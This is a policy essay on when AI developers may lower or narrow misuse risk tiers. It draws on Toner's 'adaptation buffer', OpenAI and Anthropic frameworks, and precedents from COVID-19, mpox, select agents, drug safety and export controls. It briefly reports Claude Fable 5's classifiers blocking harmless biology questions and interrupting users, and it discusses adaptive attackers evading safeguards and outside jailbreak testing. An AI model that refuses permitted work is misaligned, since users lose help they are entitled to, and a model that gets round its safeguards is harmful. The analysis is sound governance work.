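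Misuse tiers mostly concern fixed capabilities, so Toner's argument implies that safeguards on frontier models can delay wide access but not prevent it. She calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. During that time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her suggestions include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, stockpiling protective equipment and building the capacity to scale up vaccines quickly. She calls the list a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

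Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release, for example by keeping new frontier models private for months or years before similar ones become openly available. They can also forecast dangerous capabilities better, so that defenders start earlier. If a capability will spread 12 months after it first appears and a defence takes 15 months to build, defenders who start when the capability appears will finish three months late. Delaying the spread by three months, or using a forecast to start three months earlier, would let them finish on time.

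The purpose of a risk tier is therefore to preserve the buffer while others build defences. A developer that lowers the tier before those defences are ready shortens the buffer. Waiting for perfect defences helps only for a limited time, because other developers will eventually match the capability.

The current buffer may be short. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. Leicht says the leading open-source models are also the leading Chinese ones, so a dangerous capability may become freely available roughly six to 12 months after it appears in leading US models. By comparison, the White House's DNA screening policy needs about 11 months to take full effect.

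Some defences can improve faster than others. Amodei says Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that AI is uncovering flaws on a similar scale across the industry. But Anthropic can use its own frontier models and has moved more than 100 extra staff to safety and security work, advantages a small hospital doesn't have. If the hospital can't fix its flaws before attackers get similar tools, Anthropic's progress is weak evidence that the threat to hospitals has fallen.

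Toner accepts that the buffer may sometimes be too short, because AI could advance too fast or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation better at hacking. She still thinks using the available time well is a better strategy than trying to restrict access indefinitely.

### Coverage, decay and adaptive attackers

Even a strong societal defence may protect only some of the people at risk. Suppose the vaccines in the worked example reach 70% of the population, who get the full 80% reduction, and the other 30% get nothing. If attackers choose targets at random, expected harm with model safeguards in place is 440 deaths a year, which is below the limit of 500. If they choose places without the vaccine, it is 1,000. No defence reaches everyone, so requiring complete coverage would keep every tier in place forever. A more workable standard is to estimate the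 harm for the least protected large population that attackers could reach.

A stockpile can also run down. If a fifth of the vaccine expires each year, nobody replaces it, and protection falls in proportion, the 80% reduction shrinks to about 41% after three years. Expected harm then rises from 200 to about 590 deaths a year, even with model safeguards in place. Model safeguards may decay too. Clymer and colleagues expect more people to look for ways around them once a model is public, and Anthropic says it can't make guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers". This weakens the case for relying on safeguards alone, but an expiring vaccine is still unreliable. The developer needs to know who will pay to renew the defence and for how long. If the funding stops, it can usually switch a classifier back on, but it can't recall model weights it has already released.

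Attackers may also avoid the defence by switching to a disease that the vaccine doesn't cover. If half of the 10 attempts switch, expected harm is 600 deaths a year instead of 200, assuming the new disease is as deadly as the old one was without the vaccine. Switching may be difficult, though. A downgrade can also apply only to the disease with the vaccine, provided the model's safeguards can separate the two diseases.

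Broad defences are harder to avoid, so they are better grounds for lowering the tier of a whole category, although attackers may still find another target. Toner recommends universal flu vaccines and broad-spectrum antivirals, which could work against many agents. Protective equipment doesn't depend on identifying the exact disease, and spare capacity in a power grid helps whichever flaw an attacker exploits.

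The hardest objection to answer is that a defence may have succeeded only because access to the model was restricted. If a hospital has stopped every attack by novices without AI, that is little evidence that it could stop novices who use it. The defence might also depend directly on the restriction. If software maintainers get a powerful model before everyone else, they can find and patch flaws first. Releasing the model to everyone would end that head start, so the maintainers' success would be a poor reason to release it.

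A developer can partly answer this objection by testing defences in a controlled setting against attacks that use the unrestricted model, or by widening access slowly and watching the results. Neither is possible for every threat. Nobody can test a pandemic defence against a real release, and in most biological cases the effect of the restriction will remain uncertain.

### When the baseline changes instead

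Even when no defence has improved, a developer may also want to lower a tier because attackers can now get the same help from other tools or a rival's unprotected model.

OpenAI's "net new" criterion shows how the choice of baseline affects whether a mitigation justifies a downgrade. A tracked outcome must be one that can't currently be achieved at the same scale, by the same kind of attacker or for the same cost using existing tools without frontier AI. "Currently" suggests that the baseline moves over time, but the framework's example of existing tools, those "available as of 2021", suggests that it stays in 2021.

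Suppose novices had a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021. New laboratory equipment later raises that to 5%, and an AI model raises it further to 6%. The model's users are six times as likely to succeed as novices were in 2021, but only 1.2 times as likely as novices who have the new equipment without the model. A developer that switched from the fixed 2021 baseline to the current one could report much less uplift just after novices had become five times as likely to succeed without its model.

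A rival's AI model shouldn't make an outcome fail the criterion, because the comparison excludes frontier AI. Anthropic uses a similar comparison for novel chemical and biological weapons, giving the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines like these don't settle how strict one company should remain when attackers can use another company's model.

OpenAI deals with that problem in a separate clause on "marginal risk". If it can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust the safeguards that it requires in the same area. It sets three conditions:

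- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change;
- OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

In the worked example, suppose the rival's model lets every attacker triple their attempts and double their success rate. Expected harm is then 1,200 deaths a year whether or not OpenAI keeps its safeguards. The safeguards have lost their value because the threat has grown to six times the 200 deaths a year expected before the rival's release.

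Real attackers would not all switch so easily. The rival's model might be less capable, harder to use, or unavailable in some countries. Any of these differences would leave some attackers whom OpenAI's safeguards still stop, and OpenAI would need evidence about those attackers to meet the first condition. The third condition gives little protection when the rival has no safeguards, because even a weak filter would be more protective than nothing.

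OpenAI also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient, but the framework doesn't attach the three conditions to that judgement. OpenAI might therefore accept weaker safeguards after a rival's release without the public acknowledgement that the marginal-risk clause requires. Applying the three conditions to this judgement as well would close the gap.

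Anthropic argues in its policy that if one company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its plan to maintain or improve protections against known chemical and biological weapons belongs to the first group, so a competitor releasing a model without them is not by itself a reason to drop them.

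An appendix sets out three commitments that do depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
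| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" refers to a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so the first two commitments don't directly govern biological misuse. All three commitments would raise or maintain protection, and none sets a condition for weakening an existing safeguard. As thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin objects that the policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

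Anthropic also has rules for arguing that its models add little to the danger other AI systems already pose. If it considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, its public risk report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe any benefits of going ahead and what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument is a major factor in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

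These rules make it harder to claim that risk has fallen when it has risen. A developer that relaxes a safeguard because of a rival should still record the threat's severity and likelihood at their new, higher levels and keep testing for the capability. The developer's own safeguards will become useful again if the rival later adds protections to a model it still controls. They may not if the rival has released the weights, and reducing the harm will then depend mainly on defences outside the models.

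## How other fields have lowered a hazard's classification

AI developers have little experience of lowering a risk tier. Officials in public health, biosafety, drug regulation and export control have reclassified hazards for decades, but only sometimes because defences had improved.

### COVID-19 and the UK list

The United Kingdom keeps a list of high consequence infectious diseases (HCIDs), such as Ebola and pneumonic plague, which hospitals manage under special procedures. The government's guidance, *High consequence infectious diseases (HCID)*, gives six criteria covering severity, treatability and detectability. HCID status has no legal standing, according to *HCID status of monkeypox* (2022), but it determines how hospitals and public health teams respond.

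The four UK public health agencies put COVID-19 on the list of high consequence infectious diseases (HCIDs) in January 2020 as a precaution. Hospitals then had to send confirmed cases to one of four specialist centres, which had 14 beds between them for airborne HCIDs. Staff in the same room as a patient had to wear FFP3 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air.

On 16 March the agencies' representatives went through the criteria again by correspondence. The Four Nations HCID Definition and List Group's *Review of whether COVID-19 (formerly Wuhan novel coronavirus) should continue to be* (2020) records both sets of answers:

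| Criterion | January 2020 | 16 March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Acute infectious disease | Yes | Yes |
| Typically has a high fatality rate | Uncertain | No |
| May lack effective prevention or treatment | Yes | Yes |
| Often hard to recognise and detect rapidly | Yes | No |
| Can spread in the community and in healthcare settings | Uncertain | Yes |
| Needs an enhanced response | Yes | Yes, but a pandemic plan now applied |

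The disease met four criteria in January and four in March, yet the group voted unanimously to remove it from the list. The criteria don't specify how many a disease must meet, and one type of bird flu is on the list without meeting them all, so the final decision is a matter of judgement. OpenAI, by contrast, requires a tracked threat to meet all five of its tests.

Detection had improved because laboratories now had a specific test and could run more than 4,000 a day. The tests helped doctors confirm suspected cases, but there were far too few to find most infections in the country. Most estimates of the fatality rate had settled at around 1% for whole populations, with higher rates among people over 70. Public Health England's *Why is COVID-19 not a High Consequence Infectious Disease (HCID)* (2021), a reply to a freedom of information request, describes detection and fatality as two criteria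 on which "knowledge gaps no longer existed".

A fatality rate measures the danger to each patient and leaves out how many people will fall ill. A disease that kills 1% of five million patients causes 50,000 deaths, while one that kills half of 20 patients causes 10. By March the group knew that COVID-19 was spreading widely, so its estimate of the total harm should have risen even as its estimate of the fatality rate fell. An AI tier based on total deaths would probably have risen instead.

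The specialist hospital centres had also soon filled up, and by early March so had about 500 further beds in infectious disease units, according to an expert report to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). By 19 March, when the removal took effect, hospitals had admitted nearly 2,000 patients, so nobody could have followed the old rule, though the group's written review does not mention beds. The expert report also quotes evidence that measures to stop transmission make much less sense once a virus is spreading widely.

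Critics have focused on the protection that staff lost. On 13 March, three days before the review, new guidance had replaced respirators with surgical masks for routine care on general wards. The day after the removal, an official wrote in NHS England's *New HCID text for gov.uk pages* (2020), an internal email, that the removal made "a big difference on the level of PPE [personal protective equipment] required". The experts who reported to the Inquiry consider the two decisions separate, because the agencies could have removed COVID-19 from the list and kept the respirators. They also found the evidence for switching to masks weak. The guidance said masks and respirators gave similar protection against SARS, a related virus, but the direct comparison behind that claim came from two small observational studies.

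The agencies never put COVID-19 back on the list, but health officials gradually expanded their guidance on respirator use. From June 2021 they allowed respirators where a local assessment found an unacceptable risk, and in March 2022 they recommended them for infections that spread mainly through the air.

The dispute continues. In a 2026 press release published by the Doctors' Association UK, an alliance campaigning for better protection called the loss of respirators inappropriate and accused public bodies of withholding evidence about the removal. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations* recommends that future guidance account for every plausible route of transmission until evidence rules it out. But the Inquiry did not find conclusive evidence in favour of FFP3 respirators, according to the BMA's *‘Almost superhuman’ staff saved NHS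 from Covid disaster, inquiry finds*.

### Mpox, one strain at a time

The UK removed mpox (formerly monkeypox) from the same list much more gradually. All mpox had been classified as an HCID since 2018, including both main genetic groups of the virus, clade I and clade II.

In June 2022 the UK government's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens recommended removing one strain of clade II mpox, the one then spreading in the country, from the list of high consequence infectious diseases. It noted that the UK cases had not been severe and that a vaccine was available and in use. In January 2023 it extended the recommendation to all of clade II, as evidence accumulated that the illness was mild to moderate and rarely fatal. Clade I stayed on the list until February 2025, so the process took almost three years.

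NHS England's *Management of mpox following removal of HCID status* gives three reasons for the last step, removing clade I from the list of high consequence infectious diseases (HCIDs). Clade I had a low fatality rate, imported cases had not spread in the community or in healthcare settings, and eligible people were receiving a safe and effective vaccine. The official message to hospitals, *Derogation of clade I mpox*, is less thorough on severity. It compares clade II with clade Ib, one branch of clade I, but the decision also covered clade Ia, which was causing its own outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

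The main defence against mpox was a vaccine, and better drugs had little to do with the UK's decision to lower the disease's classification. Treatment was still mostly supportive, and CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service, reports in *UK no longer deems clade 1 mpox 'high consequence'* that a trial had found the antiviral tecovirimat ineffective against clade II.

Many of the protections remained. Doctors must still report suspected cases urgently and isolate patients. Health services trace contacts and offer vaccination to people at high risk. Laboratories must send positive samples for clade testing, so officials can notice if the more dangerous forms start to spread. The UK also kept its goal of eliminating transmission between people.

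In December 2024, two months before the UK removed clade I from its list, American officials kept it on their list of select agents, the germs and toxins that laboratories may hold only if they register and meet security rules. They said they needed more data. The two decisions are compatible because the British list concerns patient care and the American one concerns materials that someone might misuse, and a disease that hospitals can manage can still be worth keeping from attackers.

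### Brucella and the US select agent list

Under US law, the health department must consider four things when it decides whether to list an agent:

- its effect on human health;
- how contagious it is and how people catch it;
- the availability and effectiveness of drugs and vaccines;
- any other appropriate criteria, including the needs of children and other vulnerable groups.

The agriculture department applies similar criteria for animals and plants. Since 2018 it has also had to consider whether listing an agent would hinder research into the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list.

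In January 2025 the US health and agriculture departments removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause a livestock disease people can also catch, from their lists of select agents. The health department's final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (Federal Register, 2024), cites low mortality, rare transmission between people and the availability of treatment. The agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) adds in *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) that an attacker would struggle to infect livestock on a large scale and that there is an effective vaccine for cattle.

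The departments were mostly reconsidering a hazard they already understood, after years of complaints that the restrictions did more harm than good, rather than responding to a sudden improvement in defences. The health department's rule refers to established antibiotics and does not credit a new drug. Restrictions can also delay the defences that would justify lifting them. Researchers and livestock groups said the rules made it harder to develop vaccines and better tests. APHIS agreed, and expects the change to "greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics" (APHIS, 2024).

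The law requires a review at least every two years, but this change took almost five. The departments first asked for comments in March 2020 but did not formally propose the change until January 2024. Expert advisers to the health department met seven times in 2020. In the first round, 325 of 335 comments to the health department supported removing at least one of the species. The department later cited "strong and unanimous support" as part of its justification, but that support is weak evidence about safety because many of the commenters had to follow the rules themselves.

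APHIS received two objections. One commenter said that more than 300 veterinary workers were exposed in an incident abroad while vaccinating cattle, and that several died. APHIS replied that antibiotics are widely available in the United States and deaths are rare. Other protections continue. Laboratories should still handle *Brucella* at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, livestock outbreaks remain reportable, and the programme to eradicate the disease in livestock continues under a separate law.

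APHIS also removed African horse sickness virus at the same time, although the treatment argument was weaker for this virus. One commenter pointed out that no vaccine was available in the United States and that getting the right one from abroad could take months. APHIS answered that vaccines exist internationally and that it has emergency plans, but it didn't say how soon doses would arrive. Its better argument was that the virus is hard to spread because it needs insects to carry it between animals.

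Practical problems can prevent a downgrade, as one did in the same review. Tier 1 is the stricter class for select agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or other devastating effects. The health department proposed removing the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from Tier 1 but keeping the toxin there. After the consultation, it still believed the bacteria did not meet the Tier 1 standard, but kept them in the tier because laboratories would have struggled to apply different rules to the organism and its toxin. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* lists this as one of two departures from the proposal.

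The department also moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1 because it spreads between people and kills an estimated 40% or more of those it infects. Nine of the ten comments opposed the move. For one toxin, the department doubled the amount that laboratories may hold without registering, after the government used models to compare possible attacks. The toxin decision comes closest to what an AI developer would need, because it started from what an attacker could do with the material.

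### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared this might enable a harmless gut bacterium to cause cancer or start an epidemic. Scientists paused some experiments in 1974 and debated the risks at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975. NIH issued guidelines for the research it funded in 1976.

The 1976 guidelines prohibited several kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment. They also required some researchers to use weakened host organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. NIH had no record of accidents to learn from, so it based the levels on informed guesses. DNA from primates generally required stricter containment than DNA from more distant species, because it seemed more likely to contain something that could harm people.

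Experts who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists also tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into the bacterium and exposing mice to it. They found the modified bacterium far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from 1979 and again in the early 1980s, until most routine work needed little special containment.

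A reassuring result for one virus in one bacterium cannot show that every combination is safe, so NIH was right to proceed in steps. It also kept the framework, so institutions that receive its funding still have to follow the guidelines, local committees still review research, and the most worrying experiments still need special approval. NIH never returned to the general restrictions of 1976.

### Clozapine and CAR-T therapies

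The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a special safety programme for a medicine whose benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. In 2025 it ended the programmes for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, and for CAR-T therapies, a group of cancer treatments.

Clozapine can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells, so patients need regular blood tests. Under an FDA programme, doctors had to report the results to a central registry, and pharmacies had to check that the patient was authorised before dispensing the drug. Doctors and patients complained that this paperwork interrupted treatment and discouraged prescribing. In November 2024, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the main requirements. In February 2025, the agency stopped expecting people to take part, and it formally ended the programme in June.

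The programme itself may have kept the number of deaths low, which is the same problem as using a classifier's success to justify removing the classifier. The FDA partly avoided this problem by dropping the system that enforced the blood tests while still recommending the tests. The drug also still has its prominent warnings. The decision depends on doctors continuing to order the tests when no pharmacy will check.

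CAR-T therapies use a patient's own immune cells, which laboratories modify to attack cancer. They can cause severe inflammation and damage to the nervous system, so hospitals had to be specially certified and keep a drug for the inflammation on site. The FDA ended those requirements in June 2025, about eight years after it approved the first of the therapies, because specialists had learned to recognise and manage the side effects. By then, both the drug and the skill to use it were widespread in the hospitals that needed them. The FDA kept the warnings and the long-term safety studies in place.

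### Chipmaking equipment that China could already make

US export rules allow the Commerce Department to lift a national security control on an item because of "foreign availability". The department must first find that a country can get an item of comparable quality from a non-American source, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

In 2015 the US Commerce Department found that a Chinese company could make machines comparable to certain American plasma etchers, which cut fine patterns into computer chips. The trade association SEMI had asked for the review the year before. The US export control on these machines was costing American companies sales without keeping the technology from China.

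The control had stopped working, although the machines were no less useful to a military rival. A developer's safeguards can fail in the same way when a competitor releases an unprotected model. Other chipmaking equipment remained under control, and in 2023 the United States again restricted some advanced etching tools, using new technical criteria. The earlier finding had covered only the machines of its time, so it did not determine how to treat better ones.

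### Why officials lowered each classification

| Decision | Main ground | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Better knowledge of the fatality rate, better detection | Loss of control |
| Mpox | Better knowledge of its severity | A vaccine in use |
| *Brucella* | Reassessment of a known hazard | Existing treatments, burden on research |
| Recombinant DNA | Better knowledge of the hazard | Laboratory experience |
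| Clozapine | Experience among practitioners | Burden on patients and doctors |
| CAR-T therapies | Experience among practitioners | Better management of side effects |
| Etching machines | Loss of control | Lost sales |

None of these decisions rested on better treatment alone. Mpox and the CAR-T therapies are the closest parallels to lowering an AI threat's tier in response to better defences, because in both cases people were already using a remedy that worked. But officials removed clade I mpox partly because it proved milder than feared. If it had killed a third of its patients, the same vaccine might not have been enough to justify removing it.

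Better knowledge and better defences can each justify lowering a hazard's classification, but they can fail in different ways. Knowledge that a virus is mild stays valid unless the virus changes or the studies were wrong, while protection from a vaccine programme also depends on continued funding and willing patients.

COVID-19 is the hardest case to classify. Public Health England cited the fatality estimate and the laboratory test, and both were real reasons for the downgrade. But they arrived when the specialist beds were already full, and the agencies would have had to abandon central treatment whatever the review concluded. Describing the case as a downgrade based on better detection is incomplete without mentioning that the disease was out of control.

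### Limits of the analogy

Most of these hazards stay much the same from year to year. Clozapine is the same molecule it was decades ago, so old safety data still apply. But an AI tier covers a series of models, each of which may give attackers more help than the last. Suppose a new vaccine cuts the harm from each successful attack by 80%, while better models double the expected number of successful attacks every year. Expected harm would return to its original level in about two years and four months, less time than the UK took to remove mpox from its list in stages.

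Infectious diseases are a partial exception because viruses evolve. When the Alpha variant of COVID-19 appeared in December 2020, Public Health England's representatives argued for wider use of respirators. Technology can also change how dangerous an agent is, even if the agent stays the same. The US health department acknowledged in its 2024 rule that new methods are making it easier to create dangerous agents synthetically.

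Only the select agent list and the export controls deal mainly with adversaries. Unlike a drug's side effects, an attacker might choose to strike where monitoring is weakest. APHIS removed African horse sickness virus from the list partly because it is hard to spread deliberately. That difficulty depends on the attacker's skill, which AI could raise.

Medical regulators can also learn from routine treatment. Many patients take clozapine, so an increase in dangerous blood disorders should eventually show up in medical records. Biological attacks are too rare for an AI developer to get the same warning.

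## Where AI developers have already lowered or narrowed a tier

AI developers have relaxed or narrowed their own restrictions several times since 2019. In the main cases, no developer gave better defences outside the model as its primary reason.

| Date | Change | Ground that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages | New evidence, competition |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework | Changed scope |
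| April 2025 | OpenAI moves nuclear and radiological capability to its research list | Changed scope, because the threat is hard to measure |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from a security standard | Changed scope |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy | Changed scope, competition |
| May 2026 | Anthropic revises its novel-weapons threshold | Greater precision, by its own account |
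| August 2026 | Anthropic narrows the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 | Greater precision |
| September 2026 | Anthropic lets Claude Fable 5.1 look for software flaws | Greater precision, changed scope |

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing news stories, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

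OpenAI justified the last step mainly with new evidence. It had found no strong signs that people were misusing the smaller versions, and readers in a partner's tests found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public. Another factor was that two graduate students had published their own copy of the full model in August, so withholding the original no longer protected much.

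The closest thing to a defence was a program that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. OpenAI did not think this was accurate enough to rely on alone.

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, and some accused it of seeking publicity. No major harm from the model came to light afterwards, which gives their view some support. But this is weak evidence, because anyone could run the published versions on their own computer, where OpenAI could not monitor them. OpenAI also could not have reversed the release if it had been a mistake.

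### Persuasion and nuclear weapons at OpenAI

Persuasion was a tracked category in the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Its Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm.

OpenAI mentioned outside defences, namely an industry group that sets standards for recording where content comes from, and bills on the same subject in Florida and California. A bill protects nobody until it becomes law and companies follow it. OpenAI also did not argue that people had become harder to manipulate, so this was a change of scope.

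thezvi called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive" and reported asking OpenAI's own o3 model about it. The model found the reasoning coherent but unconvincing as strategy, and recommended putting persuasion at least on the research list. A chatbot's opinion carries little weight, but the recommendation is sensible. OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are. But persuasion lost the promises that come with a place on that list, including public summaries of findings where feasible, as well as its thresholds.

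About a year later, OpenAI included risk tiers for "harmful manipulation" in a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, alongside those for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. The European code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, so OpenAI could drop the threat from its voluntary framework but not from the one it keeps for regulators.

OpenAI was more cautious about nuclear and radiological weapons, which it moved to the research list. It said that building a working nuclear weapon requires fissile material, specialised equipment and classified expertise, and that for the same reasons nobody can fully study the threat outside a classified setting. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests whether they do. If a model showed a dangerous ability in this area, OpenAI suggests in its framework strengthening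 safeguards in consultation with the US government.

The physical barriers are real defences, but they are decades old, and OpenAI did not claim that they had improved. Its stronger argument is that it cannot measure the capability properly, which is a poor reason to think that the risk is low. That difficulty is a reason to ask a government to do the testing, and OpenAI says it will consult national security officials about how best to assess these risks.

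The argument also fits nuclear weapons much better than radiological ones, because a device that spreads radioactive material needs neither fissile material nor a classified bomb design. OpenAI calls the two risks "related but distinct", and says it will put nuclear research first because the harm would probably be much greater. That explains its research priorities, but not why radiological weapons should lose their thresholds too.

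### Anthropic's revisions to its policy

Anthropic published eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, with a public note on most of the changes. Some of the changes made the policy less demanding. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum gap between evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter deadline encouraged rushed testing. The previous version had also called for a safety margin of six times the scale, but Anthropic acknowledged that it could not reliably predict how capable a model would become with that increase.

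In May 2025, Anthropic changed how its security standard treats insiders by adding a few words in a footnote. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Whatever its practical merits, it was a change of scope, because a skilled employee who wants to steal a model is just as dangerous as before.

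Anthropic completely rewrote its policy for version 3.0, in February 2026. It added Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models. In response to competition, it also gave up unilateral commitments to pause, the change that Nathan Calvin criticised.

Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.0 also dropped the policy's cyber category, which Anthropic's public note on the rewrite does not mention. Anthropic still assesses cyber threats under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September 2026 announcement of two models, places their cyber capabilities in that framework's lower risk category and describes extensive cyber safeguards. Anthropic therefore seems to have moved cyber threats from one policy to another, much as OpenAI did with persuasion, and has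 kept protecting against them. Whether the move weakened anything depends on what each document requires when a model reaches a higher category.

Anthropic may have made a similar change for nuclear and radiological weapons. When it added a higher weapons threshold in March 2025, its note referred to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The note on version 3.3, from May 2026, refers only to a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic does not explain the narrower wording in its notes.

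Version 3.3 revised that threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The stated aim is greater precision, which leaves open whether the new threshold is easier or harder to cross. The threshold has two conditions, one on the expertise a model can replace and one on the harm the weapon could do. A revision could make one stricter and the other looser, so it may not simply raise or lower the threshold.

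Two weeks after version 3.3 took effect, Anthropic judged in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. In the same document, it said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The timing does not prove that Anthropic adjusted the threshold to suit the model, but it leaves room for doubt. A developer that revises a threshold shortly before a release could remove that doubt by also reporting the result under the old wording.

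### Biology questions on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detected one, the system sent it to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological ability. Anthropic calls this a "fallback". It chose such a broad block so that people could use Fable 5 for other subjects while it worked on a more precise classifier. It says waiting for that classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

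Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced the more precise classifier in August. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier blocks, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and learn basic biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

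A classifier can produce fewer false alarms by getting better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, or by requiring stronger signs of danger before it blocks anything. Only the second lets more of the dangerous requests through. Anthropic describes some of both, saying that the classifier now recognises finer differences and that the company has reduced a safety margin of very likely harmless requests it had blocked as a precaution.

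The 85% figure doesn't measure how much each contributed. Suppose the old classifier blocked 10,000 requests a day, 50 of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 1,500. The reduction is 85% whether those 1,500 include all 50 dangerous requests or only 25. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't give the rate of missed requests, which an outsider would need to confirm that protection had stayed the same.

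Most of the complaints were that Anthropic had not gone far enough. One observer joked that Fable 5 still would not explain where babies come from. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, says that Anthropic rewrote the safeguards rather than removing them, and that harmless requests had sometimes stopped users' sessions mid-task.

Anthropic did not lower the tier or change its thresholds. It continued to describe the danger as serious, saying that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. It did not cite better vaccines or DNA screening. It plans to vet professional biologists, and has since enrolled the first participants in an access programme it developed with the US government.

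### Cyber capabilities and the wait for patches

Cybersecurity is the nearest real test of a restriction meant to last only until defences are ready. A model that can find software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so a developer can give it to defenders first, let them fix the flaws it finds, and open it to everyone later. If the developer widened access because the fixes were in place, that would be lowering the tier in response to better defences.

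In spring 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of organisations. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Anthropic said that months of work had made its own safeguards robust enough for a general release, but did not say that defenders had finished patching.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions and is offered only to vetted users, at first a set of US organisations. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 users look for flaws in software, but still sends requests for penetration testing and for exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to its less capable Opus models. Anthropic says users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from cyber safeguards.

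Anthropic also presents the 60% as a reduction in false positives, meaning harmless content that the safeguards wrongly flag, but this is only partly right. Some of the reduction comes from a more precise classifier, and some comes from permitting searches for flaws, which the earlier safeguards restricted. Anthropic decided that the defensive value of these searches justified the risk. That decision may be correct, but it changes the scope of the safeguards and would reduce interruptions even if the classifier had not improved.

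The change could also help attackers, even with exploit writing blocked. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw and a 10% chance of turning it into a working exploit, for a 1% chance of doing both. If Fable 5.1 raises the first figure to 50%, the overall chance rises to 5%, although the model gives no help with the second step. Defenders can use the same ability to find the flaw and fix it first. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends on how quickly defenders install their fixes, so a condition about patching would make sense here.

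Anthropic's announcement contains no such condition. Its evidence is mostly about the company's own safeguards. Two outside organisations tested the cyber safeguards, and the company found no jailbreak it rated as critical. Anthropic also made it harder for rivals to collect the model's answers on a large scale and use them to copy its abilities, which could give defenders more time before an unprotected copy appears.

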